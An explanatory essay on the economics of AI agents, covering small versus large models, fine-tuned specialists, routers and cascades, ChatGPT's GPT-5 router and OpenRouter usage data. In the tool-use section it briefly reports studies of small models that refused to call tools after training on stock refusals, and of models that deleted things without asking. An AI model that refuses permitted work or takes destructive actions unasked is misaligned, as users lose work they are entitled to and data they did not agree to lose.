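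Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites billing data from Vantage, which sells software for tracking cloud costs. In that data, input tokens made up about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session. Mane also cites a study of eight frontier models in which an agent's average coding task used roughly 1,200 times as many tokens as one turn of a chat about code.

Some of an agent's calls to a model are very narrow. For example, a coding agent may have to decide which of a customer's code repositories a request concerns before it can start work. Salesforce, which sells software for building agents, says companies often give a single rented model several separate jobs: detecting what a customer wants, checking safety, citing sources and applying policy.

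### Three claims and seven arguments

Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that fits on a consumer device and runs fast enough there to serve one person's agent. They claim that such models are capable enough for agents, suit agents better than large models do, and are "necessarily" cheaper for the vast majority of calls.

Belcak and colleagues base the first of their seven arguments, on capability, on published test results. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models at common-sense reasoning and coding, and ran about 15 times as fast. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Belcak and colleagues also write that DeepSeek's distilled 7B model outperforms GPT-4o. It did so on DeepSeek's mathematics and coding tests, but GPT-4o was slightly ahead on science questions.

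Their second argument is that small models cost less to run. They say that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and arithmetic than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They cite a survey and three web articles for this figure rather than their own measurements. It is close to what size alone would predict, since the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters. The gap in arithmetic would be narrower for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, so it does about five times as much arithmetic per token as a 7-billion-parameter model, although it needs far more memory.

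*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025), a later survey, repeats the claim of a 10-to-30-fold saving. Its results table has a note that readers should fill in their own measurements, so the table adds no evidence for the claim.

The third argument is flexibility. A company can fine-tune a small model in a few chip-hours, so it can train several specialists and update them when a format or a local regulation changes. Belcak and colleagues write that this lets developers add or fix a behaviour overnight. By contrast, *Inference-Time Distillation*, by Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, describes fine-tuning as taking days and committing a team to a fixed design, which makes it impractical while an agent is still changing. Both accounts could be right, since preparing examples and testing the result can take much longer than the training run.

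The other four arguments concern the way developers build agents:

- An agent's prompts confine a general model to a small part of what it can do, so a small model tuned for those prompts should be enough.
- Software has to read the model's output, and one wrongly formatted reply can stop the agent. A model trained to use a single format should make this mistake less often.
- An agent's code can choose a different model for each call, and one model can call another as a tool. Developers can therefore introduce small models without replacing the large one.
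- Every call produces an example of the work, which the company can save and use to train a specialist.

Belcak and colleagues argue for using more models, each smaller and more specialised. A company can save money by using a smaller model without also specialising it or adding more models. Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent, switched to GPT-5.4 nano, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, for choosing the repository. It reports the saving in the title of *90% cheaper repo inference with gpt-5.4 nano*, and it did not have to build a specialised model to get it.

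NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument, although the authors present the views as their own. The company makes two of the small model families they praise, Nemotron-H and Hymba, and the Dynamo software they recommend for serving models. In August 2026 it released a free router that sends each agent request to the cheapest suitable model and is claimed to cut costs by 74%, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router*. NVIDIA's chips also run large models, so a shift to small ones could reduce some of its sales, but it could also bring in new customers who want to run their own models.

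### Moving calls to small models

Belcak and colleagues set out six steps for a company whose agent already runs on a large model.

1. Record every call that isn't part of a conversation with a person, including the prompt, the reply and any use of tools.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal or confidential information.
3. Use clustering software to group similar calls, which shows which tasks recur.
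4. Choose one or more small models for each task, judging them on ability, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each model on the examples for its task, either in full or with low-rank adapters like Apple's.
6. Retrain the models, and the router that chooses between them, as new examples arrive.

The fifth step is a form of distillation when the examples are a large model's replies, so a company should check its provider's terms first. The method also has no separate step for comparing the two models on calls held back from training, which a company would need to do before switching any real work to the small model.

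To show how much work could move, the paper's appendix gives estimates for three open-source agents.

| Agent | Purpose | Work for small models | Work for large models | Calls that could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as engineer and tester | Routine code, documents from templates | System design, debugging | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | Simple commands, messages from templates | Reasoning over several steps, long conversations | 40% |
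| Cradle | Operates a computer through its screen | Repeated click sequences | Changing screens, unexpected errors | 70% |

The paper estimates these percentages by judging which of each agent's uses of its model looked simple. It reports no counts of calls and no tests of a small model in any of the agents, so the figures are informed guesses.

Simple calls' share of all calls also differs from their share of the bill. Suppose they make up 60% of calls but only 30% of the cost, and a small model handles them for a tenth of the price. The company would save 27% of its bill, compared with 54% if every call had originally cost the same.

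Workloft, a small AI company, tested how much of its own agents' work could move to a cheaper model. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*, replayed the records of 20 jobs that had cost $109 on Claude Opus 4.8. Their software switched to the cheaper model once planning seemed to be over, and switched back whenever a step involved an error, a new file or long reasoning. This saved 2.5 to 3.6%, well short of the company's 30% target, because 38% of the steps after the switch were hard. Leaving every step after the switch with the cheaper model would have saved 43 to 62%.

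That result comes from one company's blog, and the replay did not test whether the cheaper models would have failed at the hard steps. The cheaper models were also general ones, and the software switched models partway through the job rather than by type of call. Even so, the result suggests that simple and hard steps can be more mixed than the appendix assumes.

### Whether large models understand language better

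Belcak and colleagues answer two main objections. One is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task, because it understands language better. Scaling laws, which show that performance improves with size, support this. Some researchers also think that large models have a "semantic hub", a shared internal representation that helps them apply knowledge from one language or field in another.

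"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" replies that scaling-law studies keep a model's design fixed, whereas developers can design small models differently from large ones. It also argues that a company can fine-tune a small model for its task or let it reason for longer. Agents, it adds, break problems into parts so simple that deep understanding adds little.

The finance results support the point about fine-tuning, because small trained models beat GPT-4 at labelling text. Longer reasoning is a weaker argument for small models, since the extra tokens can cancel the saving from using one. A model still has to break the problem into parts, and that may be the hardest step in the job.

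### Idle capacity

The other objection is that large models will stay cheaper because their providers serve so many customers. A provider can keep its chips busy with requests from thousands of companies, while chips reserved for one company's specialised model sit idle when that company has no requests. Belcak and colleagues call this a valid view, describe the economics as "highly case-specific" and write that "the jury is still out". That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with their claim that small models are necessarily cheaper.

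An example with invented numbers shows why the amount of work matters. Let R be the hourly rent of a processor, T the millions of tokens it can handle in an hour at full load, and u the share of that capacity in use:

cost per million tokens = R / (uT)

Suppose the processor rents for $3 an hour and can handle 10 million tokens in that time. The alternative is a general model at $5 per million tokens.

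| Load | Specialist's cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.30 |
| 50% | $0.60 |
| 20% | $1.50 |
| 6% | $5.00 |
| 5% | $6.00 |

The specialist costs about a seventeenth as much as the general model at full load, but more at 5% load. Their costs are equal at 6% load, or 600,000 tokens an hour around the clock. If a small general model were good enough and sold for $0.60, the specialist would need a 50% load to match that price.

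The support department from the earlier example, which uses ten billion tokens a year, would keep this processor at 11% load and pay $2.63 per million tokens. If it divided the work among five specialised models, each on its own processor, the load on each would fall to about 2% and the cost would rise to $13.14 per million tokens. Using more models can therefore cancel the saving from using smaller ones.

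The company could lower this cost. If the five specialists were adapters on one base model, they could share one processor, bringing the cost back to about $2.63. The company could also switch the processor off at night, but it needs enough capacity for its busiest hour, so it will have spare capacity in other hours. Belcak and colleagues expect better scheduling software, including NVIDIA's Dynamo, to make it easier to share chips among models. A company that pays by the token for a small general model, as Charlie Labs did, leaves the provider to manage capacity.

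Companies can also run a large model themselves if they have enough work for it. According to AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026), the financial technology company Revolut uses 56 Nvidia B200 chips to serve GLM 5.3, a large open-weight model, to roughly 2,000 engineers. Sharing one model among so many people helps keep the chips busy, which is an argument for owning the hardware whatever the model's size.

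Staff are a further cost, and Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that many comparisons leave it out. Evident's *Why cheap AI ain't cheap* points out that the large AI labs send engineers to help banks clean up their data and satisfy regulators, while a bank that uses an open-source model has to do more of this work itself. In the example, the support department saves $23,720 a year by running one specialist model at 11% load. At $200,000 a year, about six weeks of an engineer's time would use up that saving.

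Belcak and colleagues also accept that the industry could keep using large models because it built its systems around them first. They cite an estimated $57 billion of investment in the cloud infrastructure that serves those models. Other companies are still preparing to switch to specialised models. Calix, which sells broadband technology, plans to introduce them for network tasks in 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *Bigger AI models aren't always better*.

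### Tests on tool use

An agent may have thousands of tools, too many to describe in one prompt. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to choose among them. Each model first divides a request into steps. A search program then finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one.

The researchers began with examples written by Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 402 billion parameters, and then used reinforcement learning. To reward a good plan, they combined two scores. Precision is the share of steps that led the search program to a tool the request needed. Recall gives each needed tool a score of 1 if it came first in the search results, 1/2 if it came second and so on, then averages over all the needed tools, counting zero for any the plan missed. The reward is their harmonic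 mean:

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a request needs a flight tool and a hotel tool, and the model writes three steps. One finds the flight tool in first place, another finds the hotel tool in second place, and the third finds nothing useful. Precision is 2/3, recall is 3/4 and the reward is 0.71. The model can raise the reward by dropping the useless step or describing the hotel step more clearly.

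The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose exactly the right set of tools. Llama's figure is its best result with any method the researchers tried.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama 4 Maverick, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3, used for training | 20.5 | 41.5 | 30.6 |
| ToolBench G2, mostly different tools | 11.2 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Gorilla, one tool per request | 8.0 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
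| CRAFT, one tool per request | 53.4 | 69.0 | 47.9 |
| TaskBench, several tools in new fields | 55.3 | 72.8 | 80.6 |

Training improved the small model on every test, and some of the skill carried over to tools it had not seen. It did worse than Llama on TaskBench, where it had to plan in unfamiliar fields. Zhou and colleagues conclude that planning needs some knowledge of the field, which weakens the argument that dividing up a problem removes the need for a large model.

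Most of the team worked at Meta, which makes Llama but not Qwen, so the result doesn't favour their employer's model. But Llama 4 Maverick was released in April 2025 and was no longer a frontier model by October 2026. It is also a mixture-of-experts model with about 17 billion active parameters, so it does only about twice as much arithmetic per token as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Agents have to use tools safely as well as choose them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes small models that delete things without asking and repeat actions that change data. The researchers trained adapters for Qwen3-4B on examples that software had checked for such mistakes. Success rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, from 52% to 81% on unfamiliar ones, and from 74% to 83% in online shopping, which was new to the model. These gains are over the same model without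 adapters, so they don't show how the adapted model compares with a large one.

The researchers also found that training can make a small model worse. Widely used public data sets contain standard refusals, and training on these taught a small model not to call tools at all. Its score on one part of a common tool-calling test fell from 88.0 to 31.4. Removing the refusals from the data brought the score back up to 84.8.

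The most dramatic result, from *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues, 2025), is also the least convincing. The researchers fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on 187,542 examples from ToolBench. It passed 77.55% of ToolBench's test questions, compared with 26% for ChatGPT and 2.73% for Claude. But the general models were old versions without this training, and ChatGPT graded the answers, which didn't require running the tools. The researchers acknowledge that their model may not work with other sets of tools. They work for Amazon Web Services, which sells SageMaker, the service they used for training.

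A company may not need to train a model. Caldeira (2026), in *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*, tested five models on a catalogue of 443 tools. An ordinary 8B model given a short list of relevant tools could beat a 70B model given the whole catalogue. A fairer test of size would give both models the short list.

### Specialists in daily use

The clearest success comes from Airbnb, which checks content for breaches of its policy on prices and payments before publishing it. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, report that a fine-tuned model with about 2 billion effective parameters matched frontier models on 10,000 held-back examples, answering in under a tenth of a second at about 1% of their cost. Airbnb calls the model thousands of times a minute. Even 2,000 calls a minute come to more than a billion a year, which makes the training cost per call very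 small. Airbnb also has less reason to exaggerate than a company that sells models. The model makes a single decision rather than doing a whole agent's work, and this is the kind of call that Belcak and colleagues want to move to small models.

Ramp, a financial software company, found that its spreadsheet agent spent 17.8% of its tool calls searching for data. The company trained an open-weight Qwen model to do the searching. ZenML's *Specialized Retrieval Subagent with Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Spreadsheet Navigation* (2026) reports that the specialist was 4 percentage points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 and about as fast as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The specialist has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, so it exceeds the rough limit of 10 billion that Belcak and colleagues set for small models in 2025. Ramp sells the agent, so it benefits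 from a good result.

Other reports come from companies with a stronger commercial interest in the results. Backbase, a banking software company, tested its own 12-billion-parameter model at a large US financial institution for seven months. *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the model's resolution rate was 7.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's across 3,297 interactions. GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when Backbase published the study, so a newer general model might have done better. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained on experts' judgments beat frontier models at filtering financial documents, at much lower cost. They work for the investment firm Bridgewater and collaborated with Thinking Machines, which sells the training service they used.

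### Nambiar's banking experiment

Better instructions can also improve cheaper models. In a test described in Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark*, GPT-5 mini handled simulated telephone-company customers and succeeded in 55% of 40 attempts. Rewriting its instructions raised that rate by 22%. *Teach Your Agents What You Know (Part 2)* (kevins981, 2025) describes a similar test with an airline agent, in which GPT-5 mini, with instructions improved by analysing its failures, beat GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 used the original instructions and might have improved too with the same help.

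Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, applied this idea to a banking benchmark. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model because the same prompt can lead different models to make different mistakes. One configuration also passed difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar tested three budget settings on tasks that weren't used for tuning and counted the full cost of running each task. The publisher, O'Reilly, sells technical books and training.

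The 7% figure excludes developers' time. If the support department achieved the same ratio, its $50,000 annual bill for the general model would fall to $3,500. The $46,500 saved would pay for about 12 weeks of the $200,000 engineer's time, so the method would be worthwhile only if adapting the instructions and updating them for each new model took less time than that.

Nambiar's method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark provides this, but a bank may not learn that its agent gave a wrong answer until a customer complains. Unlike running a private specialist model, the method doesn't require a company to rent its own processor. The company can adapt its instructions for models it buys by the token, and pay nothing when no customers are asking questions.

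## ChatGPT's router: choosing a model for each question

One of Nambiar's banking agents used a cheap model for most of its work and passed difficult situations to a larger one. A company that combines models like this needs software to tell which requests are difficult. The software is called a router if it decides before any model has answered, and a cascade if it decides after a cheap model has tried. In August 2025 OpenAI built a router into ChatGPT, trying the idea on hundreds of millions of people.

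### Routers and cascades

A router predicts from the question whether the cheap model will answer it well enough, and sends it to the expensive model if not. A cascade gives every question to the cheap model first, then checks the answer and passes the question to the expensive model if the answer looks unreliable.

Let S be the small model's price per million tokens, L the large model's price, and p the share of requests that need the large model. If all requests are the same length and the software makes no mistakes, the average costs per million tokens are:

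router: (1 − p)S + pL

cascade: S + pL

Suppose S is $0.50, L is $10 and a fifth of requests need the large model. The router costs 0.8 × $0.50 + 0.2 × $10 = $2.40. The cascade costs $0.50 + 0.2 × $10 = $2.50, because the company also pays for the small model's failed attempts. Sending everything to the large model would cost $10.

*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that a cascade saves less when the small model often fails, because each failure leads to a full run of the large model. A cascade costs less than the large model alone only if p, the share of requests passed on, is below 1 − S/L, where S and L are the costs of running the small and large models. At the example's prices that limit is 95%, so almost any cascade would save money. If the small model cost $5, the limit would be 50%, and a cascade that passed on 60% of requests would cost $11, compared with $10 for the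 large model alone.

Hard questions also take longer in a cascade, since two models run one after the other. Even easy answers may arrive late, because the software has to check an answer before showing it. A router adds a shorter delay, but adds it to every request. With either method, switching models partway through a long conversation means the new model has to process the whole conversation again, because each model needs its own key-value cache.

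### The cost of mistakes and checks

A router can send an easy question to the large model, which wastes money, or a hard one to the small model, which produces a bad answer. A cascade can reject a good answer, which also wastes money, or accept a bad one. The table assumes that the large model always answers well and that the small model answers 80% of requests well. An accuracy of 90% means that the software correctly judges 90% of easy requests and 90% of hard ones.

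| Method | Cost per million tokens | Requests answered badly |
|---|---|---|
| Large model only | $10.00 | 0% |
| Router, 100% accurate | $2.40 | 0% |
| Router, 90% accurate | $2.97 | 2% |
| Cascade, 100% accurate | $2.50 | 0% |
| Cascade, 90% accurate | $3.10 | 2% |
| Small model only | $0.50 | 20% |

The mistakes add only about 60 cents to the token bill, but the bad answers can cost far more. The support department from the earlier examples, which uses ten billion tokens a year, would pay $29,700 with the 90% accurate router instead of $100,000, a saving of $70,300. It would also send out 200,000 bad answers. If each one led to a message that a human agent had to handle for $5, the extra labour would cost $1 million. The router would save money overall only if fewer than about one message in 700 needed a human agent because of a bad answer.

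The table also leaves out the cost of checking the small model's answers. One way to check is to run the small model several times and accept its answer if the attempts agree. Three attempts per question would raise the cost of the cascade in the example from $2.50 to $3.50. If the large model instead checked every answer at a third of its usual price, roughly Erdil's ratio of input to output costs, the cascade would cost $5.83.

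Simple rules for choosing a model cost almost nothing to run. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024) describes an agent that starts each step with Gemini-Pro, which was free to use, and switches to GPT-4 if Gemini-Pro fails to produce the required format after a set number of tries or keeps choosing the same action. These rules detect when a model is stuck, but they miss incorrect answers in the required format, such as a misstated refund policy.

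### FrugalGPT and RouteLLM

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that some commercial models cost a hundred times as much as others. They built a cascade that queried models one at a time until an answer scored above a threshold. They trained a small language model to score the answers, and another program chose which models to use, in what order, and with what thresholds. The cascade matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost.

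The 98% saving is a best case. A cascade costs at least pL, so if it ended with the model it was compared against, no more than about 2% of requests reached that model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) cites a more modest result from the same work, in which the cascade matched GPT-4's accuracy on the HEADLINES benchmark at a fifth of the cost.

*RouteLLM* (2024) took the other approach and predicted from the question which model would answer better. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), its training data included 80,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The developers added 120,000 artificial examples. The router learned from this data to estimate the probability that the stronger model would win on a new question. A company can then set a threshold and pay for the stronger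 model only when the probability exceeds it.

The developers built four versions of this router. One compared the new question with similar past ones, while another used Llama 3 8B, a language model that could itself have been used to answer easy questions. A router of that size adds a noticeable cost to each request. All four learned from people's preferences, which can reflect an answer's style as well as its accuracy.

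### How well routers choose

Routers may also improve quality, because a cheaper model can sometimes answer a question that a more expensive one can't, but they can also reduce it. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) compares routers with always using the largest model. The largest model averaged 70.87 across five tests, while two published routers averaged 63.68 and 65.42. On Winogrande, a test of common sense with two options per question, one of these routers scored 46.83, below even the smallest model's 52.41.

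The paper's own router averaged 73.57. Its whole advantage over the largest model came from one test of factual questions, on which the router scored 43.01 and the largest model 29.15. On the other four tests, their scores were within 1.3 points of each other. The router seems to have learned to send factual questions to another model that was better at them, a rule that a developer could have written by hand.

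*LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten routing methods on a much larger scale, with 33 models and over 400,000 results from 21 sets of questions. Most of the methods performed about equally well. Several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the benchmark's average scores when cost is ignored.

| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
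|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| RouterDC | 61.33 |
| Always the best single model | 68.01 |
| GraphRouter | 70.29 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88 |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.94 |
| Best model for each set of questions, with hindsight | 73.10 |
| Best model for each question, with hindsight | 91.64 |

The best router scored about four points higher than the best single model. Choosing one model for each set of questions would have gained five points. That choice used the test results, which no company has in advance, but a company could test models on its own past work and list the best one for each type of task. It would then only need to identify the type of each request. When someone taps a button to summarise an email on an iPhone, the button already identifies the task.

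The last row suggests that routers could gain another 20 points, but some of that gap is probably luck. If ten models guess independently at a question with four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time. Choosing in hindsight always picks a model that guessed right, but no router could have predicted which one it would be.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers, designed between 2023 and 2026, on five benchmarks. Three were simple baselines, including the nearest-neighbour method, which turns each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, finds the most similar past questions, and picks the model that did best on them. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* reports that this method was competitive with far more elaborate routers. The study traces much of the remaining gap to the routers' failure to learn which model would get a particular question right, rather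 than which model was good at that type of question.

These tests mostly compare accuracy, so they don't rule out large savings. NVIDIA's router for agents is claimed to cut costs by 74%. At the prices in the earlier example, any router would save that much by sending 78% of requests to the small model, even if it picked them at random. A buyer therefore also needs to know how many good answers the router loses in making that saving.

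### The launch of GPT-5

*RouterArena* (2025), a platform for comparing routers, describes GPT-5 as the most notable commercial product with a built-in router. Before GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT's paying users chose from a long list of models, such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the list a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*).

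On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced the list of models with a single default. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, any tools the answer would need, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Paying users could still select the reasoning model themselves.

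OpenAI kept training the router on data from its use, including when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and whether answers were measured as correct. A user who switched to the reasoning model after a poor answer therefore helped correct the router. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* noted that OpenAI did not disclose the router's design.

GPT-5 was several models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3. Each also had a mini version, which took over when a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI already planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one "in the near future".

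The router malfunctioned on launch day, which made GPT-5 perform badly, according to *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*. OpenAI fixed the fault, but users had other complaints. Many missed GPT-4o, and one Reddit post accusing OpenAI of a bait-and-switch received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Others found the routing opaque. Some suspected OpenAI of using it to send expensive requests to cheaper models, The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports.

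Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, suggested to Goldman that ChatGPT might be sending parts of one query to different models and joining answers that didn't quite agree, though he couldn't confirm this. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded a company that sells AI software, said routing feels like magic when it works and broken when it doesn't.

Five days after the launch, OpenAI gave users back some control by letting them choose Auto, which kept the router, or Fast or Thinking, which bypassed it. Paying users got GPT-4o back, and Plus subscribers could send 3,000 messages a week to the reasoning model. OpenAI advised in its *ChatGPT release notes* that most people would want Auto.

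### More reasoning, at a higher cost

Soon after the launch, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These figures count against the suspicion that OpenAI was rationing its better models overall, but individual users could still have lost out, particularly those who had been choosing o3 for everything.

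The Decoder doesn't specify whether the percentages count users or messages. If they count messages, the router formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on costs. At the example's prices of $0.50 and $10, the average cost per million tokens roughly doubles in both cases, rising from about $0.60 to $1.17 with the move from 1% to 7%, and from $1.17 to $2.78 with the move from 7% to 24%. The real increase per message could have been larger, since reasoning models write many more tokens. If the percentages count users, the increase was probably smaller, because someone who used reasoning once might have sent all their other messages to the fast model.

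On 11 December 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI described the change in its release notes as a way "to maximize choice".

WIRED, as summarised by The Decoder, reported other reasons. A person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The router also raised OpenAI's costs by sending more questions to expensive models. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.

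These explanations are compatible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many free users to accept the default without looking. The earlier figures support this, because before the router began choosing reasoning for free users, fewer than 1% of them, or of their messages, used it.

Gizmodo and The Decoder also raised a safety concern, because the router had been sending conversations with people in distress to reasoning models. But OpenAI had already changed this in October, when it began sending those conversations to an updated version of its fast model. According to the release notes, that model now handled them as well as the reasoning models did.

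### Users' preference for speed

OpenAI made several other changes that favoured speed. In September 2025, after some users complained that answers took too long, it let paying users set the reasoning model's thinking time. The new default was shorter than the previous one for Plus subscribers. OpenAI also added a button that stopped the thinking early and produced an answer at once.

In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time again because it had observed that "users prefer faster responses", and it made another small cut in February. It had also shortened the longer Extended setting by mistake and restored it on 4 February.

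OpenAI based these cuts on its own experiments and didn't publish the results. Shorter thinking also saves the company money, which gave it a second reason for the cuts. Still, the reported fall in daily use suggests that users did prefer faster answers. Most people can judge a delay more easily than whether a slower answer was more accurate, and the fast model was probably good enough for many everyday questions.

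Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and then add to the answer. If people read the first part while they wait for the rest, long reasoning may drive fewer of them away.

### How ChatGPT chooses now

Paying users kept automatic switching longer than free users, but in March 2026 OpenAI moved the option into a settings menu. In August it carried out much of the plan it had announced with GPT-5. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that Plus and Pro users now had a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both instant answers and longer reasoning, with a slider to set how much it thought. OpenAI wanted more thinking to feel like the same model taking extra time, without the change of tone or style that had been one of the difficulties with switching between models.

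On 14 September OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from instant answers to reasoning. Asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level on those plans, according to OpenAI's help pages.

By early December, the model that answered a ChatGPT question depended mainly on the user's subscription and chosen setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Free and Go users get Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and can press a Think button to make it reason for longer. Plus users choose between Instant, Medium and High. More expensive plans add Extra High and a Pro setting, which can use GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model.

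ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety, and it may move people to another model when they reach a usage limit. Business customers can still have it add thinking automatically when a question seems to need it. But most people now mainly choose how long one model should think. OpenAI still decides which model each plan includes, so it can control its costs without predicting how hard each question is.

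### What the router did and did not test

Several of the people Goldman interviewed in August 2025 expected routing to last. Jiaxuan You argued that single models were reaching their limits and that a router could keep older models useful for facts that rarely change. General models have continued to improve since then, as the results in mathematics show. Robert Nishihara, who co-founded the AI software company Anyscale, pointed out that a company with several models can upgrade one at a time. Aiden Chaoyang He, another founder, predicted that developers would alternate between routing among models and merging them into one, and this prediction best fits OpenAI's course over the following year.

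Most ChatGPT users had been using a cheap model, so a router that sent hard questions to a more expensive one could only raise the average cost. The usual argument for routing assumes that, without it, a company would send everything to its most expensive model. OpenAI had to bear the extra cost, because free users pay nothing and subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever model answers. Better answers might have brought in more subscribers, but daily use reportedly fell, which suggested otherwise.

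ChatGPT's router chose among general models that differed mainly in size and in how long they reasoned. None specialised in a subject such as law or medicine, so the router's withdrawal is not evidence against specialised models. It also chose only among OpenAI's own models, whereas a business can compare several companies' prices.

A business that pays by the token can apply the same arithmetic to its own bill. If it sends everything to a frontier model, even a simple router may save it a lot. If it already uses a cheap model for everything, a router will increase its bill and is worthwhile only if the better answers justify the extra cost.

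## OpenRouter's traffic: what paying users chose, 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT's router could choose only among OpenAI's models. OpenRouter, founded in 2023, sells access to more than 400 models from many developers through one account. Its records show which models people choose when they pay by the token and can switch freely. Customers normally name a model for each request but can let OpenRouter's own router choose. OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what customers spend, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stripe reportedly finalizes deal to buy AI model router OpenRouter* (2026).

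### A study of 100 trillion tokens

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. They worked from records of each request, such as its time, model and number of tokens, because they couldn't read the prompts or answers. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on software that sorts about 0.25% of prompts by subject, using the first 1,000 characters of each.

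Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, grew to about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Much of the growth came from Chinese models, whose weekly share rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues thought the open-weight share had settled at roughly 30%, but economists who studied the same platform found larger swings. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) reported that the open-weight share fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% by December, after xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a closed coding model, became popular.

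Among open-weight models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share during the year, although developers kept releasing them. Medium models, with 15 to 70 billion parameters, and larger ones gained share. These classes count every parameter, including those that a mixture-of-experts model doesn't use for a given token. Qwen3 235B A22B therefore counts as large, but with 22 billion active parameters it does less arithmetic per token than Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, a dense model that counts as medium. Customers may therefore have moved to larger models that cost no more to run.

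Many customers also paid for expensive models. The table shows some of the study's examples, with the average price customers paid after discounts for repeated input. The last column shows each model's use as a multiple of the small Qwen model's.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens used, relative to Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 9,100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 5,900 |
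| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | $0.39 | 4,400 |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 3 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 Micro | $0.04 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much as Qwen 2 7B, yet customers put thousands of times as many tokens through it. Programming accounts for a lot of this difference. Its share of tokens grew from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half by November, and Anthropic's models received more than 60% of the money spent on it for most of that time. A programming request often contains more than 20,000 tokens, so counting tokens gives programmers far more weight than people asking short questions. On open-weight models, more than half of the tokens went to role-play and storytelling.

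### Models and customers missing from the data

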